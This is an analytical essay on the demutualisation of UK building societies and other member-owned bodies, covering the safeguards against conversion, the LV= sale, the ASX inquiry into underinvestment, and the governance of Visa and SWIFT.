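Boards publicly justified conversion by the need for capital. A mutual can't sell shares to outside investors, so it grows mainly by retaining profits. A parliamentary group concluded in 2004 that the need for new capital was the main reason for conversions, according to Bright Law's *Demutualisation of building societies and financial mutuals in UK*. Supporters also argued that mortgages were becoming less profitable. The journalist Jules Stewart advised societies to diversify, and noted that more than half of Abbey National's products were in faster-growing lines such as life assurance and unsecured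 loans. A third argument was that shareholders would discipline managers whom scattered members could not hold to account. As late as 2006, a Northern Rock spokesperson cited the bank's strong results to argue that "mutual status does not encourage efficiency", the trade publication MPA reported.

These arguments were reasonable, but evidence from the converted societies gives little support to the one about capital. Cook and colleagues cite a 1999 analysts' report which found that all of them were trying to reduce their capital ratios. It also found that they had been better capitalised than other societies to begin with, which would suggest that the size of the reserves attracted members and managers. But in Shiwakoti and colleagues' figures, the future converters had median equity and reserves of 4.9 per cent of assets in the three years before conversion, against 5.5 per cent for the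 mutuals they are compared with, so the typical converter may have had some use for new capital. Yet its capital ratio barely rose in the first three years after conversion, and its assets grew no faster than the mutuals'.

Members had held one vote each since the nineteenth century without selling their societies. Customer control threatened the societies' purpose only when the law attached a payout to the vote, and even then managers usually called the ballot and customers approved the conversion. Bradford & Bingley shows that customers could also force a ballot on an unwilling board, but it was the last of the ten societies to convert.

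### What changed for customers

Conversion replaced a society's founding documents by definition. Evidence that its conduct changed as well has to come from its prices, lending and branches.

Several surveys from the late 1990s found that mutuals were cheaper. The accountancy firm KPMG reported in 1999 that societies' average net interest margin, roughly the gap between what a lender earns on loans and what it pays for funds, was 1.55 per cent, half a percentage point below the margin at large commercial lenders. A magazine comparison of 73 mortgage lenders that year found that the 30 cheapest over ten years were all building societies. Cook and colleagues, who collected these results, conclude that managers and short-term investors gained from conversion, while borrowers faced more expensive loans and communities lost branches. Abbey National, for example, closed several hundred small branches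 between 1989 and 1996. The Building Societies Association and one remaining society helped to pay for the research. Most of the price surveys also compare mutuals with banks in general, so they do not isolate the effect of converting.

Shiwakoti and colleagues come closer to doing so. They followed all ten converted societies from 1987 to 2007 and matched each with a society that stayed mutual and a large bank, both of which had earned similar returns on assets in the year before the conversion. The table gives their medians for the three years before and after conversion.

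| Measure (per cent) | Converted, before | Converted, after | Mutual, before | Mutual, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding that came from retail savers | 74.8 | 69.0 | 78.9 | 77.0 |
| Lending that went to home mortgages | 93.6 | 91.2 | 95.2 | 97.7 |
| Net interest margin | 3.28 | 2.00 | 3.04 | 1.33 |
| Return on equity | 22.4 | 26.0 | 16.1 | 13.6 |

Margins fell at both the converted societies and the mutuals, but they fell further at the mutuals, so the gap grew from about a quarter of a percentage point to two-thirds of a point. Part of that gap may come from mutuals cutting their margins to show members the value of staying mutual. KPMG thought some were keeping branches open for the same reason. Still, the converted societies kept more of what customers paid, and their return on equity rose while the mutuals' fell. Shiwakoti and colleagues also cite work by the economist Shelagh Heffernan,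 who found that converted societies had higher margins than mutuals on most products between 1995 and 2001.

The change in lending was modest. Three years after conversion, the typical converted society still put more than nine-tenths of its loans into home mortgages, but it had begun to take more risk. Before conversion, it set aside 0.17 per cent of its loans and similar assets for bad loans, less than its mutual partner's 0.26 per cent. Afterwards it set aside 0.11 per cent, more than its partner's 0.08 per cent.

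Conversion also did not clearly make the societies more efficient. Their operating costs fell as a share of income, but the fall was not statistically significant. Conversion was associated with a higher return on assets in the study's regression, but that measure is a poor guide to profit because it appears to leave out the interest paid to savers, which is a lender's largest cost.

Casu compared building societies with banks from 2000 to 2014, in a report for the Building Societies Association. Banks earned higher returns on equity before the financial crisis, but their returns varied much more. She calculated each institution's z-score, which is the sum of its average return on assets and its ratio of equity to assets, divided by the standard deviation of the return. The score estimates how many standard deviations profits would have to fall to wipe out the equity, so a higher score means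 a safer lender. Societies scored higher than banks throughout. Some of their later stability reflects mergers during the crisis, when other societies absorbed several of those with extreme scores.

### Did conversion cause the failures?

The fate of the converted firms became the best-known part of the story, but it is a separate matter from drift, because a society could have abandoned its purpose and still prospered. Co-op News' *The big bang; how demutualisation of building societies failed* states that the resulting mortgage banks all failed. Gosling's *MPs first draft of banking crisis history* attributes to the Treasury Committee the view that much of the banking catastrophe resulted from demutualisation. Both pieces were written for the co-operative movement.

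The claim that all ten societies failed is too sweeping, because some were sold without collapsing. Four were taken over by larger companies when they gave up mutual status, and Barclays bought Woolwich three years after it floated. Santander bought Abbey National in 2004, well before the crisis of 2007 to 2009, although Warner blames Abbey's troubles on its managers' hubris. The other four, Northern Rock, Bradford & Bingley, Alliance & Leicester and the Halifax (as part of HBOS), lost their independence during the crisis.

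Northern Rock provides the strongest evidence that conversion mattered. It borrowed heavily on wholesale markets, from other financial firms and investors rather than savers. According to Klimecki and Willmott, retail deposits supplied 62.7 per cent of its funding in late 1997, soon after it converted, but only 22.4 per cent nine years later. About half of its funding came from bundling its mortgages into securities and selling them to investors. When wholesale funding became unavailable in August 2007, Northern Rock could not replace it. The following month it needed emergency support from the Bank of England, and savers queued to withdraw their deposits.

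The law required a building society to raise at least half of its funds from its members, so Northern Rock could not have relied so heavily on wholesale money as a mutual. It very probably would not have failed if it had not converted. Conversion alone was not enough to cause the failure, since Northern Rock relied on wholesale money far more than other converted societies did.

Bradford & Bingley's failure is harder to blame on its conversion. Klimecki and Willmott put its wholesale funding at 42 per cent in August 2007, which was within the limit for a mutual, though they also report about 60 per cent before it began to cut back. Its trouble came largely from loans to landlords and to borrowers who certified their own incomes. A building society had to keep at least three-quarters of its business assets in loans secured on homes, but a loan to a landlord can also be secured on a home, so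 Bradford & Bingley could have made many of the same bad loans as a mutual.

HBOS raised 43 per cent of its funding from wholesale markets, and its risks included corporate and property lending on a scale that building society law would have restricted. It was formed when Halifax merged with the Bank of Scotland, so not all of its losses can be traced to the old Halifax.

Lenders with other forms of ownership failed too. The government had to take a stake of around 60 per cent in the Royal Bank of Scotland, which had never been a building society. Among the mutuals, Nationwide took over the troubled Dunfermline Building Society in 2009 and also absorbed the Cheshire and Derbyshire societies during the crisis. Kent Reliance, the fastest-growing society between 2002 and 2008, got into difficulty and transferred to a new bank in 2011. Rapid growth was dangerous under either form of ownership.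 According to Casu, though, building societies as a group kept earning positive returns on assets through the crisis and the recession.

Differences in size also weaken comparisons between the two groups. The converted societies in Shiwakoti and colleagues' study had average assets of £58 billion, against £12 billion for the mutuals. Nationwide was the only very large society left, so there is almost no mutual counterpart for a firm like the Halifax. Even before converting, the converted societies drew less of their funding from savers than the mutuals did. Boards that wanted to expand quickly may have been the most likely to seek conversion.

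Conversion added pressure from shareholders and pay that rewarded growth, even where the law would have allowed a building society to make the same loans. In the first half of 2007, Nationwide cut back its lending, while Bradford & Bingley's net lending rose by 92 per cent and Northern Rock's also reached a record. An unnamed senior figure at a listed bank later admitted that pulling back had been the better choice, but said that "we would never have risked the investor fury" that a slowdown in sales would have caused.

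## Mutuals that stayed mutual, and the rules that protected them

No building society has followed Bradford & Bingley onto the stock market since 2000. Shiwakoti and colleagues say this is because from 1997 the remaining societies began to make new members sign away any windfall to charity, and because most of those societies were too small to convert on their own. It matters which reason had more effect, because the founders of another organisation can copy a membership rule but are unlikely to choose to stay small.

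### How charitable assignment works

Nationwide was the largest society left after the conversions of 1997, and it introduced charitable assignment that November. According to the Nationwide Foundation's *Charitable Assignment*, the aim was to deal with people who disrupted the business by seeking a quick gain from conversion. The terms in Nationwide's *Charitable assignment* work like this:

1. Anyone who applies to open an account also applies to join the Nationwide Foundation, a charity.
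2. The applicant agrees that if Nationwide ever transfers its whole business to a company, any windfall will go to the foundation or to a charity it nominates. The member keeps only the right to have savings turned into a deposit with the new company.
3. If a conversion happens, Nationwide can hand the windfall to the foundation without asking the member again.
4. The member cannot withdraw from the agreement. Nationwide and the foundation both undertake not to release anyone, and the foundation can enforce the agreement itself.

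People who have been members continuously since 2 November 1997 are exempt, along with some special categories. A future board could stop asking new applicants to sign, but that would not free the members who already had, so a board that wanted to sell could not win their support by cancelling the scheme.

In the earlier example, a saver who planned to leave in five years gave up £200 in interest to gain a £1,000 windfall. With an assignment, the same saver would give up the £200 and gain nothing, so savers no longer have a reason to open an account in the hope of a sale.

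Assignment can also change the result of a ballot. Conversion needs the support of three-quarters of the savers who vote, so members who have signed can block it if they oppose it and make up more than a quarter of those voting. According to The Independent's *It's still too soon to write off the remaining mutual societies completely*, one million of Nationwide's eight million members had signed by spring 1999, too few to block a conversion alone. By 2024 Nationwide had 16 million members, so more than half must have joined since the scheme began, and few of them could expect a windfall.

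The Cumberland society copied the idea in November 1998 and the Newbury in February 2000. Coventry Building Society's *Charitable Assignment* is weaker because it covers only conversions within five years of a member's joining, so a speculator could wait. The Chelsea and the Skipton instead raised the minimum investment for new members to £2,500 and £2,000, which made speculation more expensive but did not remove the reward. None of these schemes removes the managers' own gain from conversion.

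### Nationwide's members refused twice, once narrowly

The first contest, in July 1997, came before charitable assignment existed. Five candidates led by Michael Hardern, a freelance butler, stood for Nationwide's board and promised members a payout. *Nationwide carpetbaggers sent packing* (Cicutti, 1997) reported that more than 1.3 million of the 3.5 million eligible members voted. The board's candidates averaged 950,000 votes and the five challengers about 350,000.

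A year later the rebels forced a vote on flotation itself, with windfalls of around £2,000 at stake. Members rejected it by 50.8 to 49.2 per cent, according to The Irish Times' *Nationwide members back board and remain a mutual*. If as many people voted as in 1997, the margin was about 21,000 votes. Shortly before the vote, The Independent reported that Nationwide had taken on 300,000 new savers since it began to require assignment. These savers could have decided the result, though some had probably joined too recently to vote. The Independent also thought that Hardern's publicity stunts had put members off.

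*Reframing Building Societies and Mutual Insurers*, by Yeoman and Tischer, names only one other society whose members rejected conversion, Leek United in 1999. Boards used procedure to avoid further ballots. After its narrow win, Nationwide said the law allowed it to refuse more votes on conversion until after its 2001 annual meeting. Britannia's board blocked a resolution from Hardern's associates as legally invalid.

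### The votes that a conversion needs

Members of a building society have no legal way to start a conversion themselves. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and building societies, explains in its guidance *Transfer procedures* (2015) that only a board can put a transfer to members. Savers and borrowers then vote separately, and the borrowers' vote still needs only a simple majority to pass. If the terms include higher pay for directors, or compensation for loss of office, members must approve those in separate votes. When deciding whether to confirm the transfer, the regulator is not allowed to consider whether the deal is a good one or whether its terms are fair.

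From 5 December 1997, HM Treasury's *The Building Societies (Transfer Resolutions) Order 1997* (1997) raised the required turnout of eligible savers from a fifth to half for a transfer to a newly formed company. A sale to an existing company in effect requires an even higher turnout.

A 50 per cent turnout is hard to reach, since only about 37 per cent of Nationwide's eligible members voted in its heavily publicised 1997 election. Yet Bradford & Bingley converted under the new rule in 2000, so at least half of its eligible savers must have voted. People evidently turn out to vote when the windfall is large enough.

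The lower voting threshold for borrowers remained a weak point. Most of the Bradford & Bingley borrowers who voted in April 1999 wanted to stay mutual. The following month, UK Parliament's *Building Societies (No. 2)* (1999), a non-binding motion from the Liberal Democrat MP Vince Cable, urged the government to give borrowers the same protection as savers by requiring a 75 per cent majority on a 50 per cent turnout.

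### Were the remaining societies too small to sell?

In 1999 The Independent judged that Nationwide was the only society left that could survive as an independent bank. The others could not compete as banks, and none had enough customers to justify the cost of a takeover. That explains much of the halt in demutualisations. But being small did not fully protect a society, since four of the ten that left the sector did so through a sale to a larger firm.

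Size cannot explain why Nationwide stayed mutual. According to The Independent's *Outlook* (1999), Bradford & Bingley was more vulnerable because it was slower than others to shut out speculators. But a comparison of two societies is weak evidence, and Nationwide's members had rejected the rebels by a wide margin before assignment began. By 1999 every other large society had some defence against speculators, so there is no unprotected group to compare them with. Size probably protected most of the small societies, while assignment has probably made Nationwide progressively harder to convert.

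### LV= and the sale that members stopped

LV=, formerly Liverpool Victoria, began in 1843 as a way for Liverpool's poor to pay for funerals. It was still a mutual insurer, with about 1.16 million members, when its board agreed in December 2020 to sell it to Bain Capital, an American private equity firm, for £530 million. Eligible members would receive £100 each, or £111 million in total, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's letter to an MP, *Update regarding the future of Liverpool Victoria* (2021).

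In BBC News' *LV= members reject sale to private equity firm Bain Capital*, chief executive Mark Hartigan said that LV= had to demutualise to survive, because a cap on a mutual's debts prevented it from raising enough money to compete with global insurers. The board also argued that members holding with-profits policies, which entitle them to a share of the insurer's profits, should not have to finance investment from which many would never benefit. Building society members with short horizons had the same reason to prefer a windfall, but at LV= the board made the argument on members' behalf.

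Politicians from several parties opposed the sale. Critics called £100 too little, questioned how open the process was and doubted that private equity was a suitable owner. LV= had also received a bid from Royal London, a larger mutual, so members could reasonably ask why it needed to leave the mutual sector.

Members voted on two proposals in December 2021. One was the sale, which needed 75 per cent of the votes cast. The other would have deleted a rule in LV='s constitution that at least half of members must vote before LV= could transfer its business to a company that was not a mutual. The regulator did not object to deleting the rule. In an earlier letter, the FCA (2021) reasoned that three-quarters of voters would still have to agree, and that a court could decide whether enough people had voted.

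The sale received 119,225 votes to 52,561, or 69 per cent, according to Global Reinsurance (2021). It would have reached 75 per cent if about 9,600 opponents had switched sides. The attempt to delete the turnout rule also received 69 per cent and failed. Only 15 per cent of members voted, so with that rule in place LV= could not have completed the transfer even if every voter had backed it.

Fewer than one member in twenty voted against the sale, and that was enough to stop it. This is the clearest case of a voting threshold keeping a mutual in place against its board's wishes. But the payout on offer was small. The average Bradford & Bingley member had received shares worth £610, and an offer on that scale might have persuaded the further 9,600 members needed to approve the sale.

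LV= then discussed a merger with Royal London, but the talks ended in February 2022 and half the board left. Royal London (2022) said it had made its offer on the understanding that LV= had no viable future alone. But in Co-operative News' *Merger talks collapse between insurance mutuals LV= and Royal London*, the interim chair of LV= cites strong trading and capital as reasons to remain an independent mutual.

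LV= was still a mutual in 2026. LV='s *Chairman's Review* (2026) reports £100 million in bonuses to members, nearly as much as the Bain deal would have paid them. Of that, £80 million came from the 2019 sale of its general insurance business, so the bonuses are weak evidence of current profits. Still, five years of independence are strong evidence against the claim that LV= had to demutualise to survive.

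### Asset locks take the prize away

Voting thresholds make a sale harder to approve, while a statutory asset lock removes members' reason to want one, because they cannot take the reserves even if they vote for a sale.

In Britain, community benefit societies, which trade for the good of a community rather than of their members, can write a permanent lock on their assets into their rules under regulations made in 2006. They may then only use those assets for the community's benefit or transfer them to another body with a similar restriction. The lock is optional, and members of a society without one can vote to turn the society into an ordinary company.

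The Co-operatives, Mutuals and Friendly Societies Act 2023 was meant to offer a comparable choice to co-operatives, friendly societies and mutual insurers such as LV=. It only gives the Treasury power to make regulations under which these bodies could make their surplus capital non-distributable, and a year after the Act passed the Treasury had made none. The mutual sector has also asked for an outside check on demutualisation. The Building Societies Association's *The Purpose of Mutual and Co-operative Business in Society* calls for the competition authority to review every proposal.

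Italy goes further. Most Italian co-operatives pay reduced tax on profits they place in indivisible reserves, which members can never share out. If a co-operative dissolves or gives up its status, the reserves go to a fund that supports other co-operatives. In France, a 1947 statute also bars members from sharing out reserves in most cases, and a co-operative needs official permission to give up its status.

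A count of conversions among asset-locked organisations would be hard to interpret, since few people campaign to sell an organisation when they cannot keep the proceeds. The more realistic danger is that a government changes the law. In 2016 Italy reorganised its co-operative banks and let the larger ones move their banking business into a shareholder company if they paid the state a fifth of their net assets. Cambiano, a Tuscan bank, did so. Even then, the rest of the reserves stayed locked in the co-operative that owned the new company.

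| Safeguard | Real attempt to sell | Outcome | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable assignment | Nationwide, 1998 | Members narrowly refused, eight months after the scheme began | Promising; its share of the credit is uncertain |
| 75 per cent majority | LV=, 2021 | Blocked a sale that 69 per cent supported | Strong when the payout is small |
| 50 per cent turnout | Bradford & Bingley, 2000; LV=, 2021 | Bradford & Bingley met it; LV= members refused to delete it | Strong against apathy, weak against a large windfall |
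| Only the board can propose conversion | Bradford & Bingley, 1999 | The board gave in after losing a members' ballot | Weak |
| Statutory asset lock | Italian co-operative banks, 2016 | The state opened an exit, for a fee | Strong against members, weaker against governments |

### Nationwide buys a bank without a members' vote

These rules all concern the sale of a mutual, but in 2024 Nationwide was the buyer, acquiring the listed bank Virgin Money for £2.9 billion. Nationwide's members had no vote on the deal. Virgin Money's shareholders did, and 89 per cent approved it, according to City AM's *Virgin Money shareholders approve £2.9bn Nationwide takeover despite analyst warnings*.

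Armstrong (2024), in *Make your membership vote count at Nationwide's AGM in July*, makes the case for a campaign that wanted a members' vote on the purchase. By his account, the Building Societies Act requires one when the price exceeds 15 per cent of members' equity and the target earns less than half its income from mortgages. He argues that the purchase met both tests, and complains that Nationwide neither published the advice behind its decision nor accepted members' request for a special meeting. He also fears that building societies will become more like banks.

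In *An update on our offer to buy Virgin Money*, Nationwide replied that it had considered the tests, that the purchase did not meet them and that the decision therefore belonged to the board. It said that Virgin Money's business banking would broaden Nationwide's range and make its income more resilient. Nationwide's own survey of 10,499 members, reported by Co-operative News, found 44 per cent in favour, 48 per cent neutral and 8 per cent opposed. Outsiders cannot settle who was right about the tests without the calculations. Even a finding that Nationwide was wrong would not have undone the purchase, because under the section of the Act reproduced in Better Regulation's *Acquisition or establishment of a business*, failure to hold a required vote does not invalidate a transaction.

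The evidence that this was mission drift is mixed. Nationwide's *Memorandum and Rules* (2024) still gives its principal purpose as home loans funded substantially by members, and lists banking among its other purposes. Business lending and credit cards fall outside that principal purpose, but the law continues to limit how much of a society's lending can go to anything other than homes. A lasting fall in the share of home loans, or worse rates for members, would be better evidence of drift. Paying customers gained no extra influence through the deal, so if Nationwide did drift, the cause was its board's wide discretion.

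Members have since had one chance to change the board. James Sherwin-Smith collected 256 nominations, just over the 250 he needed, and in July 2026 became the first member-nominated candidate on the ballot since 2005. Nationwide kept its Quick Vote button, which lets a member back all the board's choices at once. Sherwin-Smith called the contest "an unfair fight" in City AM's *Nationwide accused of picking 'unfair fight' with member board candidate*. He won 12.5 per cent, according to Nationwide's *Results of AGM* (2026), while every board candidate won at least 96 per cent. The button may have widened the gap, but the board's candidates also won easily in 1997.

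Turnout has changed far more. ShareSoc's *Nationwide's AGM* (2026) counts 9 million eligible members. About 7 per cent of them took part, compared with 37 per cent in 1997. At that level a conversion would fall far short of the 50 per cent rule, but low turnout also makes it easy for directors to expand into new business without much challenge from the members who own the society.

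## Stock exchanges that kept public duties after their members sold them

The stockbrokers who once owned the exchanges also policed them. They decided who could trade, which companies could list their shares and how to punish rule-breakers. When the brokers sold, the new shareholders acquired those public duties along with the business, a complication the building societies never had. The Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) converted in October 1998 and became the first exchange to list on its own market. A state inquiry examined the results in 2025 and 2026.

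### When brokers policed themselves

The brokers' control began as a remedy for their own bad conduct. *The Demutualisation of the Australian Stock Exchange* (Cowan, da Silva Rosa and Walter) describes a mining boom in 1872 that increased the number of stockbrokers in Sydney from 22 to 131. A broker could act for clients, trade for himself and float new companies, and clients complained that brokers hid which role they were playing. The courts had little law to apply, so in 1887 the Sydney exchange wrote its own rules on honesty and membership. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was stricter still about newcomers, and three votes against an applicant in a secret ballot of members kept him out.

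Each member broker had an equal vote, as in a building society. But the investors and listed companies that depended on the exchange had no vote, and the brokers shared an interest in high charges. The Sydney exchange became a cartel that restricted membership and fixed commissions. It lost a competition case, and from 1984 brokers had to negotiate their fees. Cowan and colleagues cite an estimate that this change gave investors about 60 per cent of brokers' gross revenue.

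Brokers who own an exchange are tempted to regulate themselves leniently and to keep rivals out. Outside shareholders have less reason to do either, but they earn more if the exchange spends less on its public duties or avoids upsetting the customers who pay its fees.

The usual argument for conversion is about the brokers. *Can Institutional Integration of Western Balkans Stock Exchanges Strengthen Monetary Transmission?* (2026) describes it as a way to resolve conflicts of interest in member-owned exchanges and speed up their decisions. In Australia, however, competition law had already weakened the brokers' control. Besides the case over commissions, the competition authority threatened to let outsiders into the Sydney exchange unless it abolished its system of limited seats. Members agreed to give up the seats in 1983, fifteen years before they gave up ownership.

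### The brokers sell

Australia's six regional exchanges merged to form the ASX in 1987. In 1994 members voted on a proposal for individual brokers to give up their membership for A$25,000 each. It won 69 per cent support but needed 75, according to the South China Morning Post. In 1998 each of the 606 members received 166,000 shares. Share prices reported by Cowan and colleagues imply an opening price of about A$4.25, so each holding was worth roughly A$700,000, or 28 times the earlier offer. The vote for conversion was 96 per cent, according to a regulator's speech published by IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators.

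Cowan and colleagues interviewed ten current and former directors, managers and members of the ASX, and studied its internal documents. They concluded that it converted mainly because competition was growing and collective decisions were inefficient. Profit after tax rose 126 per cent in its first year as a public company, and a comparison with other exchanges in the Asia-Pacific region suggested that it had become more efficient. The former members gained most. The study found only weak evidence that investors and listed companies had benefited, though it covered a short period. Many of the interviewees had helped to make the decision to convert, so they had reason to think well of it. The study is decent evidence that conversion improved the business, but weak evidence about how it affected the exchange's public duties.

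### Supervision of brokers moves to the state

After 1998, the ASX was a listed company supervising the brokers who were its customers. In August 2009 the government decided to give that job to the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the government regulator of companies and markets. In Treasury's *Press Conference, Commonwealth Parliamentary Offices* (2009), the minister, Chris Bowen, said supervision should be free of real or apparent conflicts of interest. He denied that a particular scandal had prompted the change. The change also had a practical purpose, because three companies had applied to run rival markets and the ASX could not reasonably supervise its own competitors.

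ASIC took over on 1 August 2010, and 23 ASX staff moved with the work, according to Mondo Visione. The ASX continued to supervise listed companies and to run clearing and settlement, the processes that make sure buyers receive their shares and sellers their money.

The ASX still polices the companies that pay to list on it, and listings brought in 19 per cent of its revenue in the year to June 2025. The clearest recent failure in that work involved too few resources rather than leniency. In August 2025 ASX staff confused TPG Telecom with TPG Capital, an unrelated private equity firm, and attached news of a takeover to the wrong company. The ASX cancelled 1,491 trades. The small team responsible was screening about 150,000 announcements a year, largely by hand.

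Whitfield, Holman and Debelle (2026), in *Inquiry into ASX Group*, blame that mistake partly on a lack of investment in automation. ASIC had appointed them in June 2025 after a series of failures at the ASX. Several of their interviewees also doubted that the teams supervising companies and brokers had enough staff and expertise. But the inquiry concentrated on the previous five years, so it cannot show whether the exchange enforced its rules more strictly when brokers owned it.

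### A settlement system from the 1990s

The ASX settles share trades on a system called CHESS, which dates from about 1994, when brokers still owned the exchange. In 2017 it began trying to replace CHESS with distributed ledger technology, of which blockchains are one type. It planned to launch the new system in April 2023, but by December 2021 the project was behind schedule and the ASX had given it the highest internal risk rating. In February 2022 the company nevertheless told the market that the project was "progressing well". It halted work in November 2022.

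ASIC sued over the statement. In July 2026 the Federal Court ordered the ASX to pay a A$20.5 million penalty, as reported in Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court penalises Australian share market operator over misleading statement* (2026). The ASX admitted it had no reasonable basis for the statement, though ASIC did not allege that the ASX had misled anyone on purpose.

Meanwhile the old system failed on Friday 20 December 2024. The ASX could not settle the day's share trades and had to postpone a full batch for the first time. It had only one core engineering team on the problem, so the investigation stopped for four hours on Saturday while the team rested. Engineers found the fault on Sunday with help from an overseas specialist who had worked on the original CHESS in the 1990s.

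The ASX waived some fees and set aside A$1 million in rebates for the firms affected. Those firms could not take their business elsewhere. Even Cboe Australia, the ASX's largest rival in share trading, relied on the ASX to clear and settle its trades. When a monopoly spends less on maintenance, its shareholders receive most of the savings and its customers bear much of the cost of a breakdown. The first stage of a new replacement for CHESS began operating in April 2026, and the ASX plans the second for 2029.

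### What the inquiry found about dividends and spending

Whitfield and colleagues conducted more than 140 interviews and considered over 10,000 documents. They concluded that successive boards had put short-term financial results ahead of the investment needed to keep critical systems resilient. They compared the ASX with seven exchange groups, in Japan, Hong Kong, Singapore, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands and South Korea, from the 2010 financial year to 2025:

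- Its profit before interest and tax was consistently close to or above 60 per cent of revenue, a higher margin than at least three-quarters of the comparison group.
- Its operating costs were between 23 and 38 per cent of revenue, while the group's average was between 40 and 46 per cent. The panel did not believe that greater efficiency could explain the difference.
- Over the last five of those years, it paid out 95 per cent of its reported profits as dividends, or 88 per cent of profits after adjusting for one-off items.

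Whitfield and colleagues caution that the exchanges differ in size and services. They also found that the ASX did not necessarily have an unusual number of outages, and that its capital spending had overtaken the other groups' by 2024.

The company's own records are more persuasive than the international comparison. In November 2022 an internal review of 46 critical systems rated almost 40 per cent of them outside the level of risk the board had said it would accept. The review warned that funding was not keeping pace with the systems' age and risk. A 2024 internal audit also named lack of funding as a main cause of obsolete technology.

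The parent company's board received regular updates on a 2025 cost-cutting programme from December 2024 onwards. The directors of the subsidiaries that run clearing and settlement received a detailed paper on 7 May 2025 and questioned management the next day. Management produced further documents on 9 May, and consultation with the affected staff began on 12 May.

This is good evidence that the ASX underinvested, but weaker evidence that conversion caused it. The international figures begin more than a decade after the ASX listed, so they cannot show what a broker-owned ASX would have spent. According to Cowan and colleagues, at least four of the seven comparison groups, in London, Hong Kong, Singapore and the Netherlands, had also given up member ownership by 2001. Shareholder ownership alone therefore cannot explain why the ASX spent less than its peers.

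Whitfield and colleagues point to differences in what constrains each exchange. Those in North America and Europe tend to face more competition, and governments own or influence some of the Asian monopolies, whereas the ASX had little competition and no large government shareholder. Conversion probably still contributed, because it gave the ASX owners who profited from low spending without depending on the system themselves. Brokers who owned the exchange would also have wanted low costs, but settlement failures would have hurt them directly.

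### Separating the subsidiaries without selling them

Several people who gave evidence wanted the ASX to give up clearing and settlement entirely. Whitfield and colleagues rejected this as too disruptive for a company that already had so much to repair, and recommended more separation within the group instead.

At the end of 2025, three of the seven directors on the boards of the ASX's subsidiaries also sat on the ASX's own board. The subsidiaries passed nearly all their revenue to a group service company, and their accounts recorded matching costs, which hid how profitable each service was. The three directors left the subsidiaries' boards in February 2026. The ASX also promised the subsidiaries a managing director, audit and risk committees of their own, and the power to approve their own budgets.

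As the second main remedy, the ASX agreed to build up an extra A$150 million of capital by June 2027. To help fund this, it cut shareholders' dividends from 85 to 75 per cent of underlying profit. Its chairman, David Clarke, accepted the panel's interim findings and acknowledged that the company had not always met the standards expected of it.

Some investors soon pushed for a higher payout because the ASX was ahead of schedule in raising the capital, according to The Straits Times' *Australia’s ASX says ‘turning point’ reached after trading outages* (2026). At the annual meeting in October 2026, Clarke said that the payout would stay at 75 per cent for at least the next interim dividend, and the chief executive forecast that operating costs would rise by 18 to 21 per cent. Keeping the payout at that level put the public duty ahead of dividends at a real cost, but the company made the decision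 under a regulator's order, so it does not show what the board would do without one. Not every investor wanted quick returns. Pension funds backed the reforms, according to ACSI's *Investors urge swift implementation of ASIC’s ASX Inquiry recommendations*.

It is too early to say whether internal separation works. In September 2026, Australia's central bank, which supervises clearing and settlement alongside ASIC, still judged that the ASX only partly met the bank's governance standards. The bank remained concerned that the group had not consistently given enough priority to the subsidiaries' interests and obligations, according to The Business Times' *RBA pressure on ASX persists as clearing shortcomings remain* (2026).

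### New York gave the work to a separate body, then took some back

The NYSE became part of a listed company in March 2006, when it merged with Archipelago, an electronic exchange that shareholders already owned. It moved its regulatory staff into a non-profit subsidiary, NYSE Regulation, with a mostly independent board. In 2007 the subsidiary's work of policing brokerage firms merged with that of NASD, the national self-regulatory body for brokers, to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit that no exchange owns. FINRA took on surveillance of NYSE trading under contract in 2010. When the contract ended in 2016, the NYSE took back much of that surveillance and the related enforcement.

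Because FINRA is independent of the exchange, the NYSE's shareholders have little to gain from lenient policing of brokerage firms. But the firms pay FINRA's fees and elect some of its board, which revives a milder form of the brokers' old conflict of interest. A requirement that public members outnumber industry members on the board limits this conflict, as does oversight by the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency.

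Separating a public duty from the business by contract is a moderate safeguard, because the exchange can take the duty back when the contract expires, as it did with surveillance in 2016. Separation is a strong safeguard when the law makes it permanent. The ASX cannot take back the supervision of brokers, because Parliament changed the law to move it to ASIC.

### How well did the state regulators do?

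Moving supervision of brokers from the ASX to ASIC removed the ASX's conflict of interest. It did not prove that ASIC would do the job better, and Bowen said at the time that the decision was about structure rather than skill.

The regulators had much less success with the duties that stayed at the ASX. Between January 2020 and the inquiry's final report, more than 120 outside reports covered the company's governance, capability, culture and risk management. Regulators required or requested some, and the ASX commissioned others. Whitfield and colleagues found that the number of recommendations had overwhelmed the company, which fixed individual faults without addressing their causes. Trust between the ASX and its regulators had broken down, and some interviewees doubted that the regulators had enough skill or staff. In 2024 a parliamentary committee had already urged ASIC, the central bank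 and the Treasury to improve their senior technical expertise.

Fines were a modest deterrent. The A$20.5 million penalty was about a quarter of one year's revenue from Austraclear, the ASX's settlement system for bonds. The capital charge had a more visible effect because it reduced dividends and gave shareholders a reason to want the repairs finished. State supervision was therefore a weak safeguard against underinvestment for most of the period, but became more effective once regulators made neglect expensive for the owners.

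## Visa and SWIFT, where votes followed use

Visa and SWIFT, two networks that banks set up in the early 1970s, gave the most votes to their heaviest users, whereas building society members and Australian stockbrokers had one vote each, however much business they brought. Visa runs a payment card network, and SWIFT (the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication) carries payment messages between banks. They are the closest historical tests of influence in proportion to revenue. Visa's banks turned it into a listed company in 2007 and 2008, while SWIFT still belongs to its users.

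### Dee Hock's design for Visa

Bank of America launched the BankAmericard in Fresno, California, in 1958 and later licensed it to other banks. By 1968 fraud and unprocessed paperwork were causing heavy losses, and the other banks did not trust Bank of America to fix a system it alone controlled. Dee Hock, who ran the card business of a Seattle bank, persuaded the banks to own the system jointly. In 1970 they formed National BankAmericard Inc., which became Visa in 1976.

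Hock wanted members to hold permanent rights of participation that they could not sell. He also wanted them to compete for customers but cooperate on common rules, with no bank or group of banks able to dominate. A bank's fees and votes both rose with its card volume, but no bank could have more than one ordinary seat on the board. Eight regions chose one director each, the whole membership chose five, and the smallest banks chose one. A bank with more than 15 per cent of sales could appoint its own director. Changing the by-laws required the approval of 80 per cent of the board.

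Merchants had no vote. Hock said he had wanted to include them, but the banks feared that merchants would use their votes to cut the fees they paid.

### Merchants paid and banks voted

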